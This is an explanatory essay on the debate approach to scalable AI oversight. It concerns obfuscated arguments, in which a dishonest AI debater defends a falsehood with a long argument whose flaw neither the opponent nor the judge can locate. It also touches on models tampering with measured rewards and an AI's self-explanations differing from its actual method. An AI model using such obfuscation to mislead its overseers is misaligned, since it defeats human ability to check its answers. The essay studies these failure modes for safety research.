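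The dishonest debater therefore needs many relevant subclaims about which an expert has no useful opinion. A complete tree with ten levels needs 1,023 of them, one for each fork, although a single debate uses only ten. They may be hard to find, because the facts of a subject are usually connected, and someone who is sure of a conclusion tends to know something about related matters. Factoring is unusual because, with the best known methods, a debater halfway through factoring RSA-2048 would still have no idea which interval to pick. On most questions, an extra hour of work would at least shift the odds, so an honest debater with more time could often find the right branch.

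Both debaters must also be ignorant of the same things. If the dishonest debater offers a subclaim that it can't judge but its opponent can, the opponent will know where to attack. This condition is easier to meet when the debaters are copies of one model, because if the dishonest copy can't judge a subclaim, it can expect that the honest copy can't either.

The hardest part may be ending the argument with leaves that a judge can decide. No judge can settle where commuters will live in ten years. If the forecast depends on only a few published figures, the judge can look them up, but so can the honest debater. The forecast has to depend on more checkable facts than anyone can go through. A large computer program may come closer to this than a transit plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of code that fails in a way neither debater can readily identify, even though a person can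 check a single line or function.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the human debates as a sign that debaters are likely to drift into obfuscation in some settings. Barnes, who ran those debates, has become less sure that the recipe is general. She pointed out that an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of an error over many leaves. This is easy with factors, but she thought it might often be hard, and that people might be able to tell when it was. As a test, she suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing itself and seeing whether there was a reason this was difficult.

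The most direct approach, lying about the result of the Fermat test, fails. If the dishonest debater claims that the test gave a remainder of 1 for 8,051, it has to misstate at least one step of the calculation. In the last step, for instance, 460 squared is 211,600, which leaves a remainder of 2,274 when divided by 8,051. The honest debater has run the same test and has all the intermediate results, so it can point to the wrong step immediately. It can do this just as easily for RSA-2048, which needs about 2,000 squarings. The dishonest debater could instead dispute the theorem behind the test, but the theorem's proof is short, and a debater that understands the mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed step is correct. In both cases, the honest debater's reason for knowing that the conclusion is false also helps it find the mistake. It doesn't help with the factoring argument, because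 the Fermat test doesn't show which interval contains a factor.

Barnes conceded in 2025 that it was "definitely plausible" that the recipe doesn't work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. She did not say which assumptions, but it would be enough to assume that a debater that knows a conclusion is false can usually do clearly better than chance at each fork in the argument for it. Nobody has measured how often this is true. It probably depends on how the debater came to know that the conclusion is false. A debater that worked this out step by step can often compare its own steps with the opponent's, but one that learned it from thousands of examples, as with the transit projects, may have no steps to compare.

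Even then, the dishonest debater may not find it easy to lie. Barnes considered a model that has learned a language only from untranslated texts, and so couldn't easily justify its translation of a sentence. Barnes thought it might still be quite hard to invent a false translation that didn't soon lead to a contradiction, because the false meaning would also have to make sense wherever else the same words appear.

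## Why can the judge not simply reject such arguments?

A judge who could recognise obfuscated arguments could dismiss them without finding their flaws. Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that distinguishes these arguments from honest ones and found none. A judge can refuse every argument that might be obfuscated, but then honest debaters lose whenever they need a long argument to defend a correct answer.

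### Two debates that look alike

Suppose an AI has designed a bridge, and a debater defends the design with an argument of 1,000 steps. In one debate, the bridge is safe and every step is correct, but a dishonest opponent insists that there is a mistake somewhere. In another, the bridge is unsafe and one step is wrong, but the honest opponent can't find it. The two debates look much the same to the judge, because in both the debater says that a mistake is unlikely and the opponent says that there is one but can't point to it. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the first debate and almost certainly correct in the second. A judge who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely would have to check about 990 steps without finding a mistake to be 99% sure that the bridge is safe.

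The defender may say that each step is almost certainly right. This can be true and still settle nothing. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that all 1,000 steps are right is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or about 37%. The bridge might be safe anyway, but the argument would give little reason to think so. If the chance of a mistake is 0.01% per step, the chance that the whole argument is sound rises to about 90%. The judge may therefore have to decide whether a typical step is 99.9% or 99.99% certain, and a few checks won't help much. A hundred randomly chosen steps would all turn out to be correct about 90% of the time in the first case and 99% of the time in the second.

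The judge could also treat the opponent's failure to find a mistake as evidence for the argument. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the opponent was to find a mistake if there was one. Suppose the judge initially gives the argument a 50% chance of being flawed. If the opponent would find a real flaw 90% of the time, its failure to find one lowers that chance to about 9%. If it would find one only 5% of the time, the chance is still about 49%. The debaters will disagree about which rate is closer to the truth, and a judge who doesn't know the subject has little basis for deciding who is right.

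In the factoring example, the judge can probably tell which debater is honest. The dishonest debater can object that the proof behind the Fermat test contains a mistake it can't locate, which is what the honest debater says about the list of intervals. But a mistake in so short a proof would be easy to find, while the factor is hard to find. Barnes wrote in 2025 that one hope is to find general rules for separating debates in which the debaters would easily recognise a flawed branch from those in which they wouldn't. She and Christiano had warned that practical cases would be harder to tell apart than this one, and that people have believed incorrect proofs for years.

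### Signs of a trick

A judge could refuse any argument too long to check completely, which would keep flaws from going unnoticed. One reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance, so that each could quote the other's and ask for the support behind any statement. Someone replied in the comments that this was close to how they thought debate would run in practice, but that it would work only for arguments short enough to write down. These arguments could still be longer than a person could read, because a model trained to imitate the judge could check every step. But they would have to be small compared with the computing power available for training, and debate was meant to settle much larger arguments. Honest arguments also get long quickly, as the one about the streetcar did.

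The judge could also distrust conjunctive arguments, which fail if any one of their steps fails. Li and colleagues think people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends heavily on single pieces of evidence when each piece rests on a fuzzy human judgement, and under their debate rules a debater can lose for arguing this way. The suspicion is reasonable if a historian's claim depends on twelve separate readings of ambiguous letters. If each reading has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all twelve are right is only 28%. But plenty of correct arguments are conjunctive. A bridge is safe only if all its main supports hold, and an honest debater can't change that. On other questions, the debater may be able to argue in a less conjunctive way. Barnes thought in 2025 that the honest side in the physics debates could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence,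 so that one weak point would not have lost them the debate.

Obfuscated arguments also don't follow the reasoning anyone would actually use to reach the conclusion, but honest arguments often differ from the debater's own reasoning too. Even if the judge could see how a model reached its answer, a mismatch would not show that the argument was obfuscated. Honest debaters often use shortcuts and intuitions that the judge doesn't share, and in the debate they must either justify each shortcut or argue without it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of a model whose explanation differs from its method. When Claude adds two numbers, one process estimates the total while another works out the last digit. Asked how it did this, Claude describes carrying the one, as taught in school. That explanation is a valid way to get the right answer, so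 a judge who rejected every mismatch would reject a correct argument.

Extra computing power might expose some misleading arguments. In the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024), one reply suggests giving more computing power first to one debater and then to the other, and seeing whether the winner changes. When the task is to find the best option of some kind, a critic with more computing power will often find a better one, so a poor answer would stop winning. The test is much less useful for factoring, where extra computing power hardly helps.

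### What an expert can't pass on

An expert may notice a trick that none of these tests would catch. Barnes sometimes found an argument about mechanics odd because it used forces where energy would have been simpler. But the dishonest debater only needs an argument that doesn't look odd to the judge.

A side debate about whether the argument is suspicious could work for tricks with a recognisable style. Barnes told Filan that monitors could watch for anything that looked fishy, and that the rules could ban certain kinds of argument, such as political appeals. But an honest physicist's reason for suspicion may be much vaguer, perhaps only that they have solved many problems and found that this approach usually gets messy. The dishonest debater can reply that in its own experience the approach works well.

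Barnes described how a debate would have to settle this. The honest debater claims that energy arguments worked better on each half of the problems it learned from, and invites its opponent to dispute one half. They keep splitting the disputed half until they reach a single problem that the judge can look at. But the debaters would have to remember how well each approach did on every problem, and a model that learns efficiently keeps its preference for an approach without keeping the individual results behind it. The honest debater would then be sure of its general claim but unable to say which half of the evidence its opponent was lying about, so the side debate would run into the same difficulty it was meant to resolve.

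Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are justified in being 90% confident of many answers that they could not defend to a layperson, step by step and in a reasonable time, with the same confidence. This is partly because experts use concepts that make their reasoning much shorter, and they may trust those concepts because of experience. A dermatologist who has examined thousands of moles may be right to be 90% sure that one is harmless, even if she cannot give the patient an argument that deserves the same confidence.

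### What refusing costs

If the judge never accepts an argument that might be obfuscated, a dishonest debater can't win with one. This keeps soundness but gives up completeness, because an honest debater whose correct answer needs a long argument can't win either. Barnes wrote in 2025 that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. She and Christiano had asked how to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, and had not denied that a judge could get soundness by ignoring both.

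A rule like this would also be easy to abuse. A dishonest debater could accuse any long argument of being obfuscated, and the judge would have to reject it. If that counted as a win for the accuser, "the bridge is unsafe" would beat every long argument for safety, including the correct ones. The judge would have to leave the question undecided instead, and training would then give the model no reward for the correct answer. Developers could avoid such questions or go back to rating answers by how good they look.

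### Knowledge learned from examples

The answers most at risk are those that a model knows from patterns in its data. Christiano's *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020) imagines a language model that has read plenty of English and Klingon, the language from *Star Trek*, but no translations between them, in a world where nobody speaks both. The model becomes fluent in each language and so ought to be able to translate, but no human rater can tell which of two translations is better.

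Debate doesn't easily settle what a word means. If one debater says that "qapla" means "great success" and the other says "minor success", they can cite sentences that contain the word. Each sentence is only weak evidence, so they would need to weigh many of them. To interpret any one sentence, they must also agree on what its other words mean, which may be just as hard. The model may not even be able to retrieve the relevant sentences, just as someone who can translate Spanish usually can't list the texts and conversations that taught them each word.

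One reader suggested that each debater write a complete English-Klingon dictionary, and that the judge decide which is more useful for understanding a random passage. Someone objected in reply that a person with a Spanish-English dictionary is still a mediocre translator, because a dictionary leaves out most of what a speaker knows. Barnes hoped that a false translation would soon contradict itself, but this seems more likely for large lies than for small ones. A debater that took "qapla" to mean "defeat" would contradict itself in every account of a battle, but one that slightly exaggerated the success might not.

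Models can learn to translate this way. In *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2018) trained a system without any matched texts. They could measure how well it worked because people already knew both languages, a check the Klingon example lacks.

Brown-Cohen and Irving explain why there may be no short argument to give. Computer scientists widely assume that any computation can be rewritten as steps a person could check, with only polynomial growth in the number of steps. That can still be far too many, since squaring the number of steps would turn a million into a trillion. Checking a rule of thumb that a model picked up over its whole training might require going back through all the training data.

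An answer reached by intuition can still be checkable. *Intuition*, an essay on factored cognition, quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah on mathematicians such as Srinivasa Ramanujan, who could answer very hard problems immediately. In a well-known story, a friend read Ramanujan a puzzle about a street of between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. The house numbers on either side of one house add up to the same total, and the puzzle is to find that house. Ramanujan solved it at once. Whatever his method, anyone can confirm that house 204 on a street of 288 works, because the numbers on each side add up to 20,706. The difficult cases are answers with neither a check like this nor an argument a person could follow. Barnes thought in 2025 that such cases, including translation, were easy to think of but might be relatively rare.

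Christiano and Barnes hoped to deal with such arguments by having people check once, instead of in every debate, what a model has learned. Barnes illustrated this method, called imitative generalization, with photographs of dogs. A model trained on pictures of huskies in snow may learn that snow means husky, and then fail on a husky standing on grass. The system would instead search for written instructions that help people who don't know the breeds label the training pictures correctly. They would also say beforehand which instructions seemed plausible, and would prefer "grey, fluffy and wolf-like" to "lots of snow". They could then use the best instructions to label new pictures. For a language or a science, the instructions would be far too long for anyone to read, so people would need debate or something similar to judge them. Barnes told Filan that she and her colleagues had no version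 that seemed likely to work, and Christiano called his sketch for Klingon a "vague hope".

Christiano expected the problem to become more common as models learn things that no person knows, for example by writing code and seeing what works. Hiring better-informed raters would not help in such cases. One of his examples is a model that recommends a business plan because it intuitively predicts that the plan will make a lot of money. Users who ignore such advice may fall behind competitors who take it, but those who follow it can judge the model only by the results, and training a model on measured results can reward it for tampering with the measurements.

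## Have people faced arguments too complex to refute before?

Lawyers, investors and mathematicians have all faced arguments they couldn't check. The best-documented cases aren't quite obfuscated arguments, because either the author knew where the flaw was or a determined reader could find it. The problem may be worse than the historical record shows, since people would still believe an obfuscated argument that had worked. But the known cases show which defences people have tried.

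### Statutes and document dumps

Robert Moses controlled much of New York's public building for decades without holding elected office. Brown-Cohen and Irving, in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, cite Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* to explain how. Moses drafted laws with a few key phrases in them, and the legislators who passed them didn't know how much power they were giving him. In one of Caro's examples, the Triborough Bridge Authority, which ran toll bridges, was supposed to close once it had paid off its bonds. Moses added a provision that let it issue new bonds to replace the old ones, so it never had to pay off its debt and close.

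Moses knew exactly what he had hidden in the bill and where. Another skilled drafter who read it with suspicion could have found it too, which is why Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest involving an equally competent "anti-Robert Moses". Debate should work well in cases like this, because an opponent with the same legal knowledge would recognise the trick.

Burying an opponent in documents works differently. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a company with something to hide may hand over a million pages with one damaging memo among them. Someone who reads a page every ten seconds would need about 2,800 hours to read them all. Paying for that is expensive, but twice as many readers would take half as long, and whoever reaches the memo will probably understand what it means.

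Courts respond partly by deciding which side has to search and sort the records. In *Kozlowski v. Sears, Roebuck* (1976), a person burned when their pajamas caught fire asked Sears for records of similar accidents. Sears objected that it filed complaints by customer name, so nobody could find the relevant ones without searching the whole index. The court rejected this because it would let companies avoid giving up evidence by keeping bad files. Under federal rules, parties must now produce documents either as they normally keep them or sorted to match the request. When records are too long to examine in court, a party can present a summary but must let the other side see the originals.

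These rules depend on somebody being able to find the problem. Sears could search its own files, and a lawyer can compare a summary with the originals. If neither side can find the flaw, ordering one side to look for it or giving the other side every page achieves nothing.

### Bad loans among good ones

A seller of financial products can hide a flaw that buyers can't find even when they see everything. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) showed this for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pay out from a pool of loans. The simplest CDO in the paper pays a fixed amount unless too many loans in the pool default. Economists had argued that pooling protects buyers from sellers who know which loans are bad, because the bad loans average out in a large mixture. Arora and colleagues considered a seller who makes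 many pools and decides which loans go into each.

Boing Boing (2009) illustrated the result with a seller who builds 1,000 CDOs from 1,000 classes of mortgages. Suppose each class and each CDO contains 100 loans. As in the researchers' model, ordinary loans default half the time, but the loans in some classes, called lemons, always default. Suppose 20 classes are lemons, and only the seller knows which.

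If the seller sorts the loans at random, a typical CDO gets two bad ones, and about 51 of its 100 loans default, give or take five. A CDO that pays as long as no more than 60 default fails a little under 3% of the time. If the seller instead picks 50 CDOs and puts twelve bad loans in each, their failure rate rises to about 17%. The ten extra bad loans in each are the square root of the pool's size, roughly the number that Arora and colleagues' construction uses. The other 950 CDOs now have slightly fewer bad loans and fail slightly less often, but on average four or five more CDOs fail across the portfolio, and buyers still pay the price of a randomly sorted portfolio.

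Buyers can see which loans went into which CDO. To find the trap, they would look for a small group of CDOs that draw unusually often on the same few classes. A buyer with unlimited computing power could try every set of 20 classes, but there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ of them. Arora and colleagues showed that the task is equivalent to the hidden dense subgraph problem, which asks for a small set of points in a network with more links among them than chance would produce. Clever methods might catch a trap in a portfolio as small as this one. But computer scientists believe that no feasible method finds a well-hidden trap in a large portfolio, and if they are right, no real buyer can tell such a portfolio from one without a trap. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove the tampering even after the loans have defaulted.

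Arora and colleagues did not show that any seller had done this, and they thought historical data might not reveal it. Their result also isn't an example of an obfuscated argument, because the seller knows which classes are bad. An honest debater that was a copy of the seller would have the same private information and could name them. Another of their examples makes the difference clearer. A seller multiplies two large numbers to get one of 1,000 digits, then offers a contract that pays only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of a factor. Goldman Sachs would have no idea what to pay for the contract, but the seller chose the factors and can estimate its value. If the seller had instead taken the number from a list of unsolved factoring challenges, neither of them could estimate the contract's value.

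A buyer who can't tell where a seller has hidden bad loans can still estimate how much damage they could do. The seller's sorting matters only because each CDO stops paying when defaults pass a cutoff. If every CDO passed on whatever its loans paid, the portfolio's total payout would be the same however the seller arranged them. The buyer could therefore detect the danger without locating the bad loans, by recalculating the payout with ten more bad loans in a pool, which is a form of sensitivity analysis. Arora and colleagues also designed derivatives that resist tampering in their simple setting. These defences help when the buyer can calculate the effect of an error and choose a less fragile product, but not when someone has to judge whether a bridge is safe and the failure of any one support would bring it down.

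### Proofs that people believed

In mathematics, people who publish flawed proofs usually believe them. In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Kempe removed that region, coloured the rest and put the region back. If its neighbours used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a chain of connected regions, for example red and green. With five neighbours he sometimes needed two swaps, and he had checked that each swap was harmless on its own. In 1890 Percy Heawood drew a map of 25 regions on which either swap worked alone, but making both gave two neighbouring regions the same colour.

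Kempe didn't know about the flaw in his proof, but it was far easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. His paper was eight pages long, and one well-chosen map exposed the mistake. It probably went unnoticed for eleven years because nobody had much reason to look for it. The four-colour theorem is true, so readers could never have come across a map that needed five colours and concluded that the proof must be wrong. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument does know that it must be wrong, but not which step to test.

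The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. Groups describe symmetry. A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, and together they form a group. Simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are made, and the theorem lists every finite simple group. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one part was missing until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in more than 1,200 pages.

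Mathematicians often have to use results that they can't verify themselves, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, use the classification of finite simple groups to study how trust and consensus work in such a large project. Some of the mathematicians involved set out to prove it again, and were only partway through when Thomas wrote *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (2015). A new proof can support a conclusion without anyone finding the mistakes in the old one, but it takes a long time, and its writers may repeat mistakes if they rely on the same earlier results.

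In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished checking the original proof by computer. Over 24 days, its staff directed dozens of AI agents that produced about 43.1 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes most of the errors as minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. But it describes 34 departures from the published record as noteworthy, about one for every 440 pages.

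The most serious one concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The Chinese news site Huxiu dates the faulty argument to 1986 and reports that one of its key claims fails for the group PSL₂(49) (*AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩*, 2026). *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) notes that the theorem itself is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe proving it by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

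A reader who counted each of the 34 problems as fatal would have had to reject the whole classification. The conclusion survived because people and AI agents could repair them all. The chance that a long argument contains a mistake can therefore be much higher than the chance that its conclusion is wrong. This offers only limited reassurance about debate because a dishonest debater, unlike the mathematicians, is defending something false, so its argument must contain at least one flaw that nobody can repair.

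### A known step that nobody can settle

Mathematicians still can't agree about a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, even though they know which step is in question. The conjecture is about sums a + b = c of whole numbers with no common factor. In 5 + 16 = 21, the different primes that divide the three numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product, 210, is much larger than c. In 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product, 30, is smaller than c. Sums like the second are exceptions, and the conjecture limits them. It says that for any power greater than 1, only finitely many sums have a c larger than the product raised to that power.

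In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University claimed a proof of the abc conjecture based on hundreds of pages of new theory. That November, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that someone who claims a proof is responsible for convincing other mathematicians, who have no duty to try to understand it. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto in 2018 to discuss the proof with Mochizuki and concluded that it broke down at a step called Corollary 3.12. A journal published by Mochizuki's institute accepted his papers anyway.

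Project LANA, an international group led from ZEN University in Japan, is now trying to put the theory into a form that Lean can check. According to the project's July 2026 report, as summarised in ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many members still couldn't see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. The project suspended judgement because it couldn't tell whether the proof had a gap or its members hadn't understood the theory deeply enough.

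LANA also disagrees with Scholze and Stix about what is wrong. In passages of its report that a reader quoted on Woit's blog, under *Various and Sundry* (2026), LANA accepts their objection to one way of making the argument but says Mochizuki's strategy doesn't depend on making it that way. The strategy needs a different claim, which LANA could not prove but did not find obviously false. Woit, who writes as a non-expert, thinks that this confirms a gap in the same place and that the journal's refereeing failed. Mochizuki is working on a Lean version too. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) describes it as a communication tool and outlines the code for the disputed step.

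Mochizuki's argument takes a lot of work to answer, but it isn't obfuscated, because the critics can point to the step they doubt. The dispute shows that debate can also fail when the debaters find the right leaf but the judge can't decide whether it's true.

Most mathematicians treat the conjecture as unproved, which places the burden of proof on Mochizuki. They can do this because nobody has to act on the abc conjecture by a deadline. Someone deciding whether to close a bridge may not be able to wait fourteen years, and treating its safety as unproved in the meantime is already a decision about whether to close it.

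### What a proof checker can't check

Mathematicians have also hesitated over a proof because they couldn't examine all of it. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after several years the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales then organised a formal proof, in which a computer checks every step against the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof took 20 work-years.

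An author can also choose to take on the burden. According to *Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2023), a talk on another formal proof, Scholze publicly challenged people in 2020 to check one of his own theorems by computer, and they confirmed it.

A formal proof removes the difficulty of finding the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The checker goes through every step, so neither side has to know where the flaw is, and it doesn't matter whether the author hid it or missed it. Formalizing most results used to take too much work, but Hales notes that in 2026 Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

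However, people have to check that the computer has proved the right statement. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so setting a, b and c to zero gives a solution. Nobody could prove this version, but Lean would accept a proof of a true statement that differs slightly from the intended one.

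Some statements are also long. The definitions needed just to state the classification take about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that those definitions are right. In other cases the code proves less than a reader might assume. Of 290 OpenAI results published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

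Outside mathematics, much of a dispute may be about assumptions that no proof can establish. An engineer could prove in Lean that a bridge will stand if its steel has a certain strength and the river stays below a certain level. Inspectors would still have to test the steel, and hydrologists would have to predict the floods. A dishonest debater could hide a flaw in an argument about the steel or the floods.

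## Why does recursion fail when debaters have limited computing power?

Lean can verify a proof of 43 million lines because a computer checks every line. Recursion was meant to let a judge trust a huge argument in ordinary language after following only one path through it, but the theorem behind that hope assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Later results show how much of the theorem still holds when their computing power is limited.

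### What a polynomial-time debater can prove

Barnes and Christiano never expected anyone to build debaters with unlimited computing power. They had hoped that a model could use its own representation of a problem to handle arguments that would be exponentially long in human terms, and unpack only the parts a judge needed to see. By December 2020 they thought this had been too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

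MA is short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin is a wizard who can find any proof but may lie, and Arthur is a king with an ordinary computer and a coin to toss. Merlin sends one written proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if Arthur has a checking method that meets two conditions:

- When the answer is yes, some proof makes Arthur accept with a probability above 2/3.
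- When the answer is no, every proof leaves the probability that he accepts below 1/3.

Arthur can make his chance of error as small as he likes by repeating the check with new coin tosses. If he runs it 101 times and goes with the majority, that chance is less than 1 in 1,000. If he couldn't toss coins, the class would be NP.

Barnes explained to a reader that Merlin's proof corresponds to an argument that a debater has written out in full. Debaters limited to polynomial time can write out only arguments of polynomial length.

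Computer scientists believe that MA is far smaller than PSPACE or NEXP, although nobody has proved it. An argument with 2¹⁰⁰ steps is too long for any real debater to write out. A computer that checked a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to finish.

Barnes and Christiano offered the bound as an analogy, without proving it. They admitted that complaining about MA might seem academic, but they thought the limit had caused serious problems in their debates between people.

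### Writing everything down

Debate does work for arguments that a debater can write out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves this by modelling the judge as a human-judgement oracle, a black box that answers one yes-or-no question per query.

In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher asks an AI to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results. A computer can do the statistics, but whether a flaw is clear depends on human judgement, so that step is a query to the oracle. The debaters can also query the oracle, but they do so by predicting what a person would say, so only the judge's queries take up a person's time.

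The debate is short. One debater carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including its prediction of every human judgement. The other points to one step it considers wrong. The judge checks that step by asking a person at most one question, and the first debater wins if the step is right.

If the first debater is honest, every step is right and its opponent has no error to point to. If it is dishonest, its final answer is wrong, so at least one step must be wrong. The honest opponent finds that step by carrying out the instructions itself and looking for the first place where its results differ from the first debater's.

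For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, where log T is the number of times one can halve T before reaching 1 (about 20 for a million steps). The number of questions for the judge doesn't grow with T. The judge also has to read the location of the disputed step, which takes only 20 binary digits in a computation of a million steps. The method is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can follow it with a reasonable amount of computation. A dishonest debater loses even if it has unlimited computing power.

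Another version of the protocol uses recursion successfully. The first debater states what the computer's memory should contain halfway through the computation. The second debater disputes the first half if the stated memory is wrong and the second half if it is right. They repeat this until only one step is left. The second debater always knows which half to pick, because it has run the whole computation and can compare the stated memory with its own.

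People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judges whose answers vary. Suppose the first debater predicts that 75% of raters would call a study clearly flawed, and its opponent objects. Raters then vote, and the first debater wins if the share who call the study clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

The number of votes this takes depends on how much small errors in the predictions can change the final result. If shifting every probability by at most one percentage point can shift the final probability by up to K points, the judge needs a number of votes proportional to K². For a conclusion that requires 1,000 separate judgements to be right, K is about 1,000, so K² is a million. Checking all 1,000 steps would take less work. Even when K is 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million votes because its constants are large. Constants don't need to be small in a proof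 about how the number of votes grows, so a practical version could probably use far fewer.

The main drawback is that a debater has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The method saves the judge from reading a long argument, but it covers only arguments that a person with enough time could have checked in full. The debaters may also propose their own plan and defend it, as they would if the researcher had asked only whether caffeine helps. In that case, the results cover NP and, when K is small, MA, both with access to the human oracle. These results take debate up to the limit that Barnes and Christiano described, but not beyond it.

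Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human answers very accurately, and they leave open what happens when those answers are wrong.

### When the AI knows more than it can write out

A model can write out a million short steps, but its reasoning may become far longer than that when translated into steps that people can judge. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving give the extreme case of reasoning that takes the AI t steps and a person t¹⁰⁰. Ten AI steps would then become 10¹⁰⁰ human steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

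They therefore added a second oracle, D, to represent the AI's learned shortcuts, alongside the human-judgement oracle, H. Both can answer yes, no or "I don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and some that H can't. They assume that the AI can break down any single answer from D into steps that H can judge, and that the amount of computation this takes depends on the question.

For example, an AI that has read thousands of trials might see at once that students dropping out had biased a study's results. A person might have to answer 1,000 small questions about the participants to reach the same conclusion. If the whole review takes 1,000 AI steps like this one, writing it out in full would take 1,000,000 human steps.

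Recursion seems to avoid nearly all of this work:

1. The first debater writes down the 1,000 AI steps and its answer to each.
2. The second debater points to one answer that it considers wrong.
3. The first debater writes out the 1,000 human steps behind that answer.
4. The second debater points to one of those.
5. The judge checks it, asking a person at most one question.

The debaters have written about 2,000 steps instead of 1,000,000. With five levels of 1,000 steps each, they would write 5,000 steps instead of 10¹⁵.

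If D can answer every question, the second debater can compare its answers with its opponent's and pick the right step to challenge. A dishonest debater can prevent this by building its argument from questions to which D returns "I don't know" and answering them anyway. Suppose 999 of its answers are right and one is wrong, and neither debater knows which one is wrong. A false claim that a 12-digit number is prime can take this form if the argument splits the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges of about 1,000 each.

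A random guess would find the wrong answer in only one debate out of 1,000. To be sure of finding it, the honest debater has to work through the human steps behind every answer, which brings the total back to 1,000,000 steps. A model might be able to carry out that many, but at five levels the total would be 10¹⁵.

This trick isn't available when the only oracle is human judgement, because both debaters can predict the right answer to every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2026) proposed protocols that recover part of the saving from recursion, but both protocols depend on how easily a few hidden errors can overturn the conclusion.

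Lechner and colleagues doubt that an AI's advantage over people comes mainly from computing power. They think even a very capable AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. When an AI seems to solve such problems, as AlphaFold did in predicting protein shapes, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. D can represent such knowledge better than the 2018 debaters with unlimited computing power could.

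However, debaters in the two-oracle model start out with their knowledge, whereas real debaters have to learn from the judge's verdicts. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems that debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes if they work together, but can't learn at all if they compete.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time*, published in February 2026, introduced a measure of the judge's work called Debate Query Complexity. This is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly when the debaters have unlimited computing power. The judge can choose which bits of the question and the transcript to read. For every problem in PSPACE, the judge needs only about log n bits, up to a constant factor, where n is the length of the question in bits. (The full theorem is about PSPACE/poly, which allows a different judging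 procedure for each question length.)

The proof uses circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. One debater writes down the output of every gate in a circuit that computes the answer. The other names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. In a circuit of 1,048,576 gates, the gate's number takes 20 bits to write. The judge reads those 20 bits plus the gate's two inputs and its output, for a total of 23 bits. For example, if both inputs are 1 and the gate should then output 1, but the first debater wrote 0, the judge has caught a lie.

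To cover all of PSPACE, the debaters first hold a full debate of the kind Irving and colleagues described. One debater then works out, gate by gate, what the judge's verdict should be, and the other looks for a mistake in the calculation.

A judge can't do much better than this. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places to look next, so 20 bits can lead to only about a million places in total. A judge who read far fewer bits could never look at some parts of a million-bit question, even if the answer depended on them.

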